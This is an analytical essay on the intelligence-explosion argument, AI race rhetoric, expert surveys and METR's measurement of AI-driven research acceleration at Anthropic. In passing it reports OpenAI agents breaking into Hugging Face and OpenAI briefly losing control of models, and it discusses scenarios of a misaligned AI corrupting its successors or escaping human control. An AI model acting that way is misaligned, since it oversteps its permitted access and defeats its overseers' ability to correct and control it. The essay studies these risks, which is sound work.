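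Evidence about Congress is rougher. *What Washington Says About AGI*, published in January 2026, used one AI model to search for every member's public statements about AI and another to score them. Few members had said anything that took AGI seriously, and those who had didn't divide clearly by ideology. The analysis found nothing substantial from 151 members, according to a narrated version on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). The paper also concluded that both parties were "fixated on China".

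The author warns that this kind of scoring is subjective and noisy. Members of Congress may also have views on AGI that they keep quiet about, and the study predates the summer's incidents. Still, if the study is broadly right, many legislators who hear "AI race" will think of China long before they think of losing control of AI.

Officials are also starting to use AI to inform their views. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports on a Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff. In it, 27 percent said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025, which put AI level with experts and web searches. Some officials may now first encounter the race argument in a chatbot's summary.

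In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security specialists between 30 April and 15 July, 87 percent of whom had worked for the US government or still did. The specialists most often named misuse by adversaries as a top threat, but 87 percent of respondents also saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years.

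Respondents also estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe and said how much risk they would accept. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, describes the second answer as their tolerance for continuing to pursue global AI leadership. Among those who answered both questions, 61 percent put the risk at or above their own limit. That figure slightly overstates how many found the risk unacceptable, since a person whose estimate equals their limit would still accept it.

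These specialists aren't typical officials. More than 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, supported the survey. Their caution also hadn't become policy. In a January memorandum, Hegseth had told the armed forces that moving too slowly was the greater risk.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili, who co-authored the survey, oversimplifies its results by saying respondents are "very confident" that AI will escape human control within a decade. Most of them said only that the chance was 10 percent or higher, which doesn't mean they are confident it will happen.

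Foreign policy experts mostly expect events, rather than arguments, to change governments' minds. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future* that more than 70 percent of the 350 experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations said a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. The experts were predicting how other people would react, but Amodei did give the attack by OpenAI's agents as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

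### What changes an expert's mind

Most experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel changed their views only slightly between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The institute twice asked experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

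The panel's experts may have changed their minds further since the spring, because AI has beaten some of their forecasts by years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. An AI solved one in 88 hours in the autumn of 2026.

That helped change the mind of Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who regularly interviews leading AI researchers. He had once suggested a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. Earlier in 2026, he would still have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He now expects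 AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Patel says he changed his mind over about three months, while debating the question and watching AI's progress in mathematics. By his account, he had asked Amodei two years earlier why AI models that knew so much couldn't connect ideas from different fields and make discoveries. They then did so hundreds of times in mathematics. He also cites METR, an independent organisation that tests AI, which spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI.

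In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still says that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that it is naive to expect them to automate all office work. But he changed his mind about how much AI could do without those abilities, especially in AI research, where companies care more about whether a method works than why it works.

Patel's account is limited evidence because it is a single case and people often misjudge what persuaded them. Those who change their minds dramatically are also more likely to write about it than the panellists who barely moved. And Patel changed his mind about when superintelligence would arrive, which is a different question from whether competition makes it dangerous. But his case suggests asking sceptical experts, before arguing with them, what AI would have to do to surprise them. If AI has already done it, the speaker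 can start with that example.

Informed people can also agree about what to do even when their forecasts differ widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel hosted the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. They agreed that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a treaty.

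## What does the intelligence-explosion argument say, and how strong is it?

Erdil and Kokotajlo were debating an idea that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far outdo any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so this machine "could design even better machines". Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

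Good was too sure that an intelligence explosion would happen. AI now helps to build better AI, and there is fairly good evidence that this speeds up progress. But an explosion also requires the speed-up to keep growing. That depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the remaining research gets harder, which nobody knows yet.

### The loop, with numbers

In the modern argument, an intelligence explosion can begin before any machine beats people at everything. AI already writes code for new models and runs experiments on them, and each better model can take over more of the work. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this loop recursive self-improvement, whether people still do almost all of the research or none of it. Each improvement also uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones, which works against the loop.

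A simple model includes both effects. Suppose research effort grows in proportion to AI capability, so AI that is twice as capable does twice as much research in a month. Let r, the returns to research, be the number of times capability doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of capability then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Since the AI works twice as fast after each doubling, the next one takes 2^(1/r - 1) times as long as the last.

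If the first doubling takes six months, the next two depend heavily on r:

| Returns to research | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 1.4 times as much | 6, 4.2 and 3 months |
| r = 1 | 2 times as much | 6, 6 and 6 months |
| r = 0.5 | 4 times as much | 6, 12 and 24 months |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, so that fact alone doesn't refute the argument. The outcome depends on how quickly they get harder to find. In the bottom row, AI keeps improving itself indefinitely, but progress still slows down. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, estimates from past research on algorithms suggest that r could be below 1 but has a good chance of being above it.

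Values of r close to 1 are very hard to tell apart at first. The first two doublings take 11.6 months in total if r is 1.1, and 12.5 months if r is 0.9. Measurements of AI capability are too rough to detect that difference reliably. But the tenth doubling takes about three and a half months if r is 1.1, and about a year if r is 0.9. A company could be well into the process before it knew whether r was above or below 1.

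In the r = 2 series, the doublings shrink so quickly that all of them together, however many there are, take about 20 months. The tenth lasts about eight days and the twentieth about six hours. Taken literally, the formula implies that AI would become infinitely capable before the end of the second year. The formula must stop holding by then, because some factor it leaves out will have become dominant, so the 20-month figure is not a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

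Such formulas have failed before. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a famous 1960 model that fitted this kind of curve to world population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. The curve had described population growth well for a while, but it was a bad guide to how that growth would end.

### Chips, experiments and factories

The model assumes that twice as much effort produces twice as much progress. In practice, researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and share a limited supply of chips for experiments. If doubling the effort raises output by only 60 percent, the r = 2 doublings take 6, 5.3 and 4.7 months, which is a much gentler acceleration. The r = 1 doublings take 6, 7.5 and 9.4 months, so progress slows down instead of staying steady.

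A shortage of computing power is the most obvious reason for this to happen. A million AI researchers could think of more experiments than they have the chips to run. Some experiments also take time however many chips are available, because a researcher may have to train a whole model to learn whether an idea works. And AI can't produce more chips by thinking alone, because someone has to mine the materials, build the factories and supply the electricity.

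How much these limits matter depends on what the AI is improving. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill distinguished three possibilities in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025):

- In a software explosion, AI improves algorithms and training methods while running on much the same chips.
- In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips.
- In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also build more chips, along with the factories needed to make them.

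A software explosion could be the fastest because it wouldn't require new hardware, but a fixed supply of chips might also stop it early. A full-stack explosion would start more slowly and could go much further. So even if a software explosion stopped, a slower feedback loop that includes chip design and manufacturing might still start.

Ord's main contribution is to account for the time each cycle of self-improvement takes. The usual equations treat self-improvement as continuous, as if AI became slightly better at every instant and immediately used the improvement. In practice, developers have to finish training a model before they can use it to develop the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He proves that capability can grow to infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every cycle takes at least a week, only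 a limited number fit into a year, so capability stays finite however large the improvement per cycle.

How long each round of AI self-improvement takes depends on what is being improved. Ord estimates that AI might redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but that better methods of initial training take months to develop and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. He expects the very short loops to run out of improvements quickly because they improve only a small part of the system.

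He therefore expects progress to go through several phases, with no point at which its graph goes vertical. It starts at the pace human researchers can manage, then accelerates as AI takes over their work and shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, progress settles at a new, much faster pace, and eventually levels off as it approaches some limit.

Even if no doubling could take less than a month, growth could still be very fast. In the r = 2 case, the first six doublings would take about 18 months, and capability would then double every month. It would grow about 4,000-fold over the following year, unless it hit another limit first. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous even without an explosion. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never grew, each year would bring a decade of progress, and safety researchers, companies and governments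 would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

### Thorstad's doubts

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, denies that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have offered very little. One of them, the philosopher David Chalmers, claimed that a more intelligent designer will always be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, whose design ability was only somewhat greater than an average person's, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that many people as intelligent as Turing couldn't have done what he did.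 Both replies seem right. More recent defenders rely on measured returns to research instead. Their evidence has a similar problem, as Ord shows, because returns measured over a limited period can't establish what will happen later.

Thorstad's most substantial objection is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, the figure was less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteen-fold.

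The chip example supports the other side on the size of r. Forty-three years at two years per doubling is about 21 doublings. If the research needed rose eighteen-fold over that period, each doubling took only about 15 percent more research than the last. In the simple model, that gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold. Drug research seems to have a much lower r, and nobody can be sure which of the two fields AI research will resemble. The chip figure also measures transistor counts, and doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't make its owner twice as good at research.

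Thorstad also objects that in chess, Go, weather forecasting and the prediction of protein shapes, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains. Anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to computing power would have to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. Ord replies that whether the gains in games count as linear depends on the scale. Players' strength is usually measured in Elo points, and each fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed amount. A chess program that gains points at a steady rate is therefore improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of winning, and neither scale is obviously the right one. This reply doesn't work for weather forecasting, where progress is measured by how often forecasts are right.

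Bottlenecks are another of Thorstad's reasons for doubt. If AI could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the rest not at all, the whole process would become at most ten times faster. That is a good argument against an explosion in Good's sense, but Ord considers that same tenfold speedup dangerous. Thorstad set out to refute a claim about machines that exceed people by as much as people exceed mice, and his reasons for doubting it don't rule out a smaller acceleration that companies and governments couldn't handle.

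### Reed's doubts

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that this would produce an AI that is good at everything. Reed argues that most skills require practice, and that an AI confined to a data centre has very little to practise on. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. An AI that improved itself against tests might score very well on them and be much less impressive at other tasks.

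Programming is an exception because the internet is full of actual programs, while for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. No public archive records the steps people took to negotiate with a militia or raise money for a company, so an AI that writes fluently about those things may still do them badly. Even in programming, tests can overstate an AI's ability. Reed reports that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted on one well-known test.

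Reed considers three replies. The first is that AI could learn from far less data, as people do. Reed answers that this doesn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist. The second is that AI could practise in simulations. But a simulation has to contain the right answers, and often only real customers, voters or opponents can supply them. Reed compares this to spending weeks planning how to win a twelve-hour board game and finding the plan useless within about five minutes.

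The third reply, which is harder to answer, is that an AI wouldn't need to know everything when it left the data centre if it had become extremely good at learning on the job. Reed doubts that AI researchers could perfect this ability without varied real problems to test it on. But enormous numbers of customers bring AI companies real problems every day. Reed's argument implies that this experience is valuable, so a company with a widely used product may be less isolated than the argument requires.

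AI research is also mostly programming and experiments, with results that are fairly easy to check. The loop could therefore run within AI research even if AI remained poor at running a business. An AI with such uneven skills might still be hard to control. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face needed little skill beyond hacking. Reed's argument is a strong reason to doubt that automated research would quickly produce an AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental work, but a much weaker reason to think that such research would be safe.

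### What the measurements show

So far, progress has been uneven in roughly the way Reed would expect. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It cautions that the acceleration may not extend to other work.

METR's latest tests show a similar pattern. An AI's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according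 to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A doubling time that stayed at 3.6 months would mean very rapid exponential growth, but an explosion would require the doubling time to keep falling. Even a falling doubling time might not be enough to prove an explosion. Ord points out that an AI's time horizon could rise towards infinity because the AI had stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even if it was still bad at everything else.

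The best evidence on the loop itself comes from METR's eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic, which helped change Dwarkesh Patel's mind. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Different ways of analysing the main index of test scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

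METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent of it, but says this is a guess. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model. So AI is helping people at Anthropic a lot, but it isn't yet building its successor alone.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That reason is believable, but it is also an example of the problem the race argument describes, in which competition keeps the public from seeing how fast the race is going. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of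 how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, even though its own *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers let the public track how they allocate computing power.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed one new model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported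 in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

Things may have changed within weeks, or an interview may be less rigorous evidence than an internal measurement. Both statements could also be true. If research is getting harder as quickly as AI is getting better at it, AI can do a large and growing share of the work while progress continues at the same pace, as in the middle row of the table.

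In December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms, rather than more computing power, have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan says outside estimates have typically been too high. This makes a software explosion somewhat more plausible, since it suggests that a developer can improve its models a lot without a much bigger training run. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a shortage of chips could still slow the search for better algorithms. He also doesn't say how many of those algorithms AI discovered.

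### Will the speed-up feed on itself?

Doubling a company's research output gives a one-time increase in its rate of progress. An intelligence explosion requires the extra progress to produce a further speed-up, which a single measurement of "twice as fast" can't show.

Tom Davidson, who has built some of the most detailed models of the loop, makes this distinction in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. He divides the loop into three stages. In the first, better AI provides more research labour, and he now thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed. In the second, more labour has to produce more research, even though the supply of chips hasn't sped up to match. A doubling of the pace rules out the view that a shortage of chips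 would block almost any gain from extra labour, but a shortage could still limit progress later, which Davidson always considered more likely. In the third, more research has to produce better AI, and here he has changed his mind only a little. He concludes that it "could go either way".

Others are more alarmed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but this depends almost entirely on the assumption that the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress accelerating further. That is worth taking seriously, because METR saw far more than the public can. But Anthropic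 redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and a limit that starts to matter only at four times the old pace might not be visible at twice that pace.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

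AI researchers were divided long before any of this evidence existed. Grace and colleagues asked them to suppose that AI did nearly all research and development, and to say how likely the resulting feedback was to make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was "about even" (41 to 60 percent), as it had been since 2016. The survey is now three years old, but that answer is still close to Davidson's view.

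### Five claims that often travel together

A campaigner might say that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and that whoever gets there first will either rule the world or lose control of it. That single sentence makes five claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. An explosion will happen. This depends on the returns to research and on the supply of chips, and the evidence doesn't settle either.
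2. It will happen soon. This depends on when AI can do most AI research. Someone can expect that within a year or two, as many people now do, and still expect progress to slow down afterwards.
3. It will be fast. In March 2025 Davidson thought the most likely result was three years of AI progress in one year, with ten years in one as a possibility, according to 80,000 Hours. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress in a few years. A model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad describes, has intelligence growing a thousandfold in just under 18 months and approaching infinity at 18.
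4. The leader will gain lasting power. If a leader's AI progressed ten times faster than before, a rival three months behind would be two and a half years behind at the old pace. But rivals can steal or copy models, and nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. A software explosion might also favour a single company, while one that required new factories would favour countries that build quickly.
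5. People will lose control. Ord worries that one AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it. Whether it would get the chance depends on how well alignment and supervision work, as well as on speed.

People can also lose control of AI without an explosion, as OpenAI briefly did in July with models that were far from superintelligent. And people could stay in control through an explosion, as Aschenbrenner hopes the United States would with a long enough lead. The last two claims in the list matter most to anyone explaining the race, because the fourth is a reason to hurry and the fifth is a reason to stop.

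## What goes wrong when the intelligence explosion is oversimplified?

Few people who warn of an intelligence explosion have time to distinguish those five claims, and critics blame the shortened message for several kinds of harm. Their most convincing criticism is that telling governments "whoever gets there first wins everything" gives them a reason to race. Wrong dates and lurid scenarios probably make speakers somewhat less credible, but there is little sign that talk of inevitability makes the public give up. Speakers can also mislead people by being too cautious, because most recent forecasts of AI progress have been too low.

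### A reason to race

Someone who believes that a few months' lead will decide who rules the world can accept that AI is dangerous and still refuse to wait. In Situational Awareness, the best-known case for racing, Aschenbrenner writes that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, and he calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" for the same reason. If he is right, warning a government about an intelligence explosion could help start a race, even when the speaker wants to prevent one.

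The atomic bomb is the usual precedent. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. For example, its leaders accepted a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. That example is weaker than it looks, since Germany had surrendered two months before the test, but the scientists' general point doesn't depend on it. People who wrongly think they are in a close race will take risks they would otherwise refuse.

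### From an essay to Congress

Aschenbrenner published his 165-page series in June 2024. Policymakers and national security officials passed it around, and Ivanka Trump praised it online, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) relayed several of its predictions to a wider audience, including that superintelligence would be the country's "most important national defense project".

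Five months later, on 19 November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent Congress its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners had approved. Its first recommendation was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a defence priority rating for what they need to buy.

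*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure a national project, reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before it "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner's essay. The essay therefore may not have produced the recommendation, even though the timing and the metaphor fit.

But the commission could have got the idea without Aschenbrenner. Sam Altman had reportedly warned intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in 2017. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the proposal to his colleagues, gave a different reason in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He had told them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to notice. He didn't mention Aschenbrenner's essay in the published interview, which Axios had shortened. Aschenbrenner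 may well have made the proposal easier to take seriously, but nobody has shown that he caused it.

If the commissioners did borrow from Aschenbrenner, they left out an important part of his argument. He wanted a long lead partly so that the United States would have time to stop and check its systems. The commission's recommendation doesn't mention safety. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger that people might lose control of AGI, he responded by talking about which country should have it. He said he would "rather have the United States government with this capability" than China's, though he added that there were risks to confront along the way.

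As the claim that China was racing spread, people also stated it with more certainty. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner and an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Yet his argument for urgency was fairly modest. He said that countries which exploit rapid technological change first "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power". Such a shift falls far short of permanent domination, and it would hardly justify the risk of building a technology that might escape control.

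Comparing AI development to the Manhattan Project encourages people to imagine a single finish line, because a bomb project ends when the bomb works. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* asks how wise a "Manhattan Project" for electricity or computers would sound. If AI is more like electricity, being first matters much less.

Two years later, the United States has no such programme. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared the essay's forecasts with events up to May 2026. By then the leading labs had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions on computing power, and the Trump administration had loosened export controls that Aschenbrenner expected to tighten. An executive order of November 2025 used Manhattan Project language, but it aimed to get national laboratories to use AI for science. Some of Aschenbrenner's dates run to 2028 or later, so he could still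 be right.

Not everyone who expects an intelligence explosion wants to race. The AI Futures Project's researchers expect one, but its *Early US policy priorities for AGI* names understanding what is happening in AI and "preparing to coordinate with adversaries" as the two core priorities for the United States. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that believing the winner takes all should put people off racing. A rival who shares that belief has strong reason to steal the leader's research or attack before it is finished. The rival might hold back if it thought it could win, but that would require a dangerously close race, which is what Aschenbrenner most wants to avoid.

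The prospect of an intelligence explosion makes people want to race only if they also believe that the leader will control what it builds. This message is seriously dangerous because the reasoning is valid once someone accepts both beliefs, and because officials do talk this way. However, there is no documented case of a government deciding to build faster when it would not have done so anyway.

### Dates that pass

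A forecaster who names a year risks more than most listeners realise. Suppose she gives a breakthrough a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 12 percent in 2029, with the rest later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but she gives a 75 percent chance that the breakthrough won't have happened by the end of it. Her median, the date by which she thinks it is as likely as not to have happened, is in 2029. If a headline gives only "2027", she will probably look wrong even if her forecast was excellent.

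*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, describes month by month a future in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and AI kills humanity, and another in which the leading American company slows down in time to regain control. Kokotajlo and his coauthors explained that 2027 was their most likely year but that their medians were later, with Kokotajlo's at 2028. The later dates were easy to miss, because the title gives only 2027 and few readers of a story check its footnotes for a probability distribution.

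Short descriptions of the report left out its uncertainty. A reporter for Understanding AI, who had joined a role-playing exercise that Kokotajlo ran, wrote that the report "argues that AI systems will soon achieve human-level intelligence" and then rapidly improve themselves. This turns one detailed possibility into a flat prediction, though the sentence is reasonable for a newsletter and close to what the authors believed.

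In November 2025, Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario and that his estimate was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, which made a modest revision sound as if he had set a date for the end of the world and then moved it.

The scenario also included smaller predictions that anyone could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. They were grading their own predictions, but they had published them in advance and their main result was unflattering. At that pace, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle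 of 2029.

Then AI progress sped up. In the scenario, AI roughly doubles the pace of a leading company's algorithmic progress by the end of 2026. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate measures something slightly different, but it is surprisingly close. By November, Kokotajlo thought an intelligence explosion before 2029 was more likely than not. 2027 hasn't started yet, but anyone who stopped paying attention in January would think that events had already refuted him.

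Some people in power did draw that conclusion. According to Transformer, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". This is probably the most consequential example of a forecast losing credibility, but it is hard to say how much the dates mattered, because the administration wanted to sell chips abroad and had other reasons to welcome this conclusion. Sceptics had also objected before any of the dates passed. Two months after Aschenbrenner suggested 2027 for AGI, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) challenged the assumptions behind that date.

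Studies of tornado warnings disagree about the effects of false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), based on a survey of 4,162 people in the American southeast, found that the number of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether people took shelter. People hear tornado warnings many times and can easily act on them, which isn't true of forecasts of superintelligence. A missed date for superintelligence might therefore matter more, because there are few successful forecasts to set against it, or less, because most people have forgotten who predicted what.

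Forecasts with dates can also earn credibility. Dubach credits Aschenbrenner with predicting that models would improve by "thinking" for much longer before they answered, and that electricity would limit the growth of data centres. Aschenbrenner's political forecasts did much worse. Dubach chose which predictions to count, and some were common knowledge among specialists, but readers can at least check them, which they can't do with a warning that AI might become dangerous "soon".

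A missed date seems likely to do real but limited damage, most of it from presenting the earliest likely year as the expected one.

### Inevitability and resignation

People who believe an intelligence explosion will happen whatever anyone does have no reason to write to a politician about it. The AI Now Institute argues that public talk of AI gives the technology "a sense of agency and momentum" that makes its current path look inevitable and so harder to contest. It says the supposed race with China adds to this impression.

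The clearest example of such resignation is Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Its leaders hardly despaired, but they treated other companies' behaviour as something they could not change and adjusted their own promises to fit.

The public shows little sign of the same thing, since most Americans still want AI companies to slow down. They may think a slowdown is hopeless, so this doesn't rule out resignation, but they haven't come to accept the current pace.

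Climate campaigners have argued about messages of doom for longer, and psychologists have tested them. *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy facts about climate change did the most to increase the proportion of people who shared information on social media, raising it by about 12 percentage points. But they also made people less willing to work through a tedious task that paid for planting trees. The gloomy message stressed how bad things were without claiming that nobody could stop them, so this isn't quite a test of inevitability. It does suggest that a message could attract plenty of attention while making people do less.

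Yudkowsky's career shows that despair and activism can go together. In 2022 he published an essay proposing that AI safety researchers aim for "death with dignity", because he thought humanity had almost no chance of surviving. Three years later he was promoting a book in which he asked governments for an international ban. The resignation charge remains plausible, but it has the least support of the five.

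### Science fiction and company hype

Details make a scenario easier to picture and less likely to come true, since every detail is one more thing that has to happen. Details also make the scenario look like fiction. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. They see one advantage in this, since a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence won't start a war to stop a rival from building it. But such a government also won't prepare for losing control of superintelligence.

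Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave their 2025 book a blunt title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It avoids two of the problems above because it gives no date and doesn't suggest that anyone would win the race. "Anyone" includes the reader's own country, which matters to people who want their country to get there first. The title is also conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to make sure that nobody builds one. But the title expresses no doubt, while most AI researchers put the chance of extinction far below certainty, so a reader could easily mistake an unusual view for the consensus.

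It is also easy to leave out the "if". Understanding AI described Soares as a writer "who believes that superintelligent AI will kill everyone". That is accurate, but a reader who assumes that superintelligence is coming will take it as a prediction that everyone will die, when the authors meant to give a reason to stop building it.

The book became a bestseller and divided readers. Adam Becker's hostile review in The Atlantic was headlined "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", which reflects a common suspicion that talk of all-powerful AI helps the companies selling it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, recommended the book while saying he was sceptical that AI was on course to cause human extinction. Publishers choose favourable quotations, so his is little evidence of what other generals think. But it shows that a serious reader can reject the title's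 conclusion and still think the argument deserves a hearing, which the newcomers at Soares's Harvard talk gave it.

The suspicion of hype is more damaging when the speaker stands to profit. Around the time his essays came out, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that bets on AI-related companies, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Fortune found former colleagues who thought he had repackaged hype for investors. One former OpenAI researcher said that he either no longer believed the existential risk was a big deal or was "arguably being disingenuous". His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, saw the fund as proof of sincerity, because Aschenbrenner was investing in line with what he had written. Both could be right, since the fund shows that he really expects AI to become very valuable but not whether he thinks people can control it.

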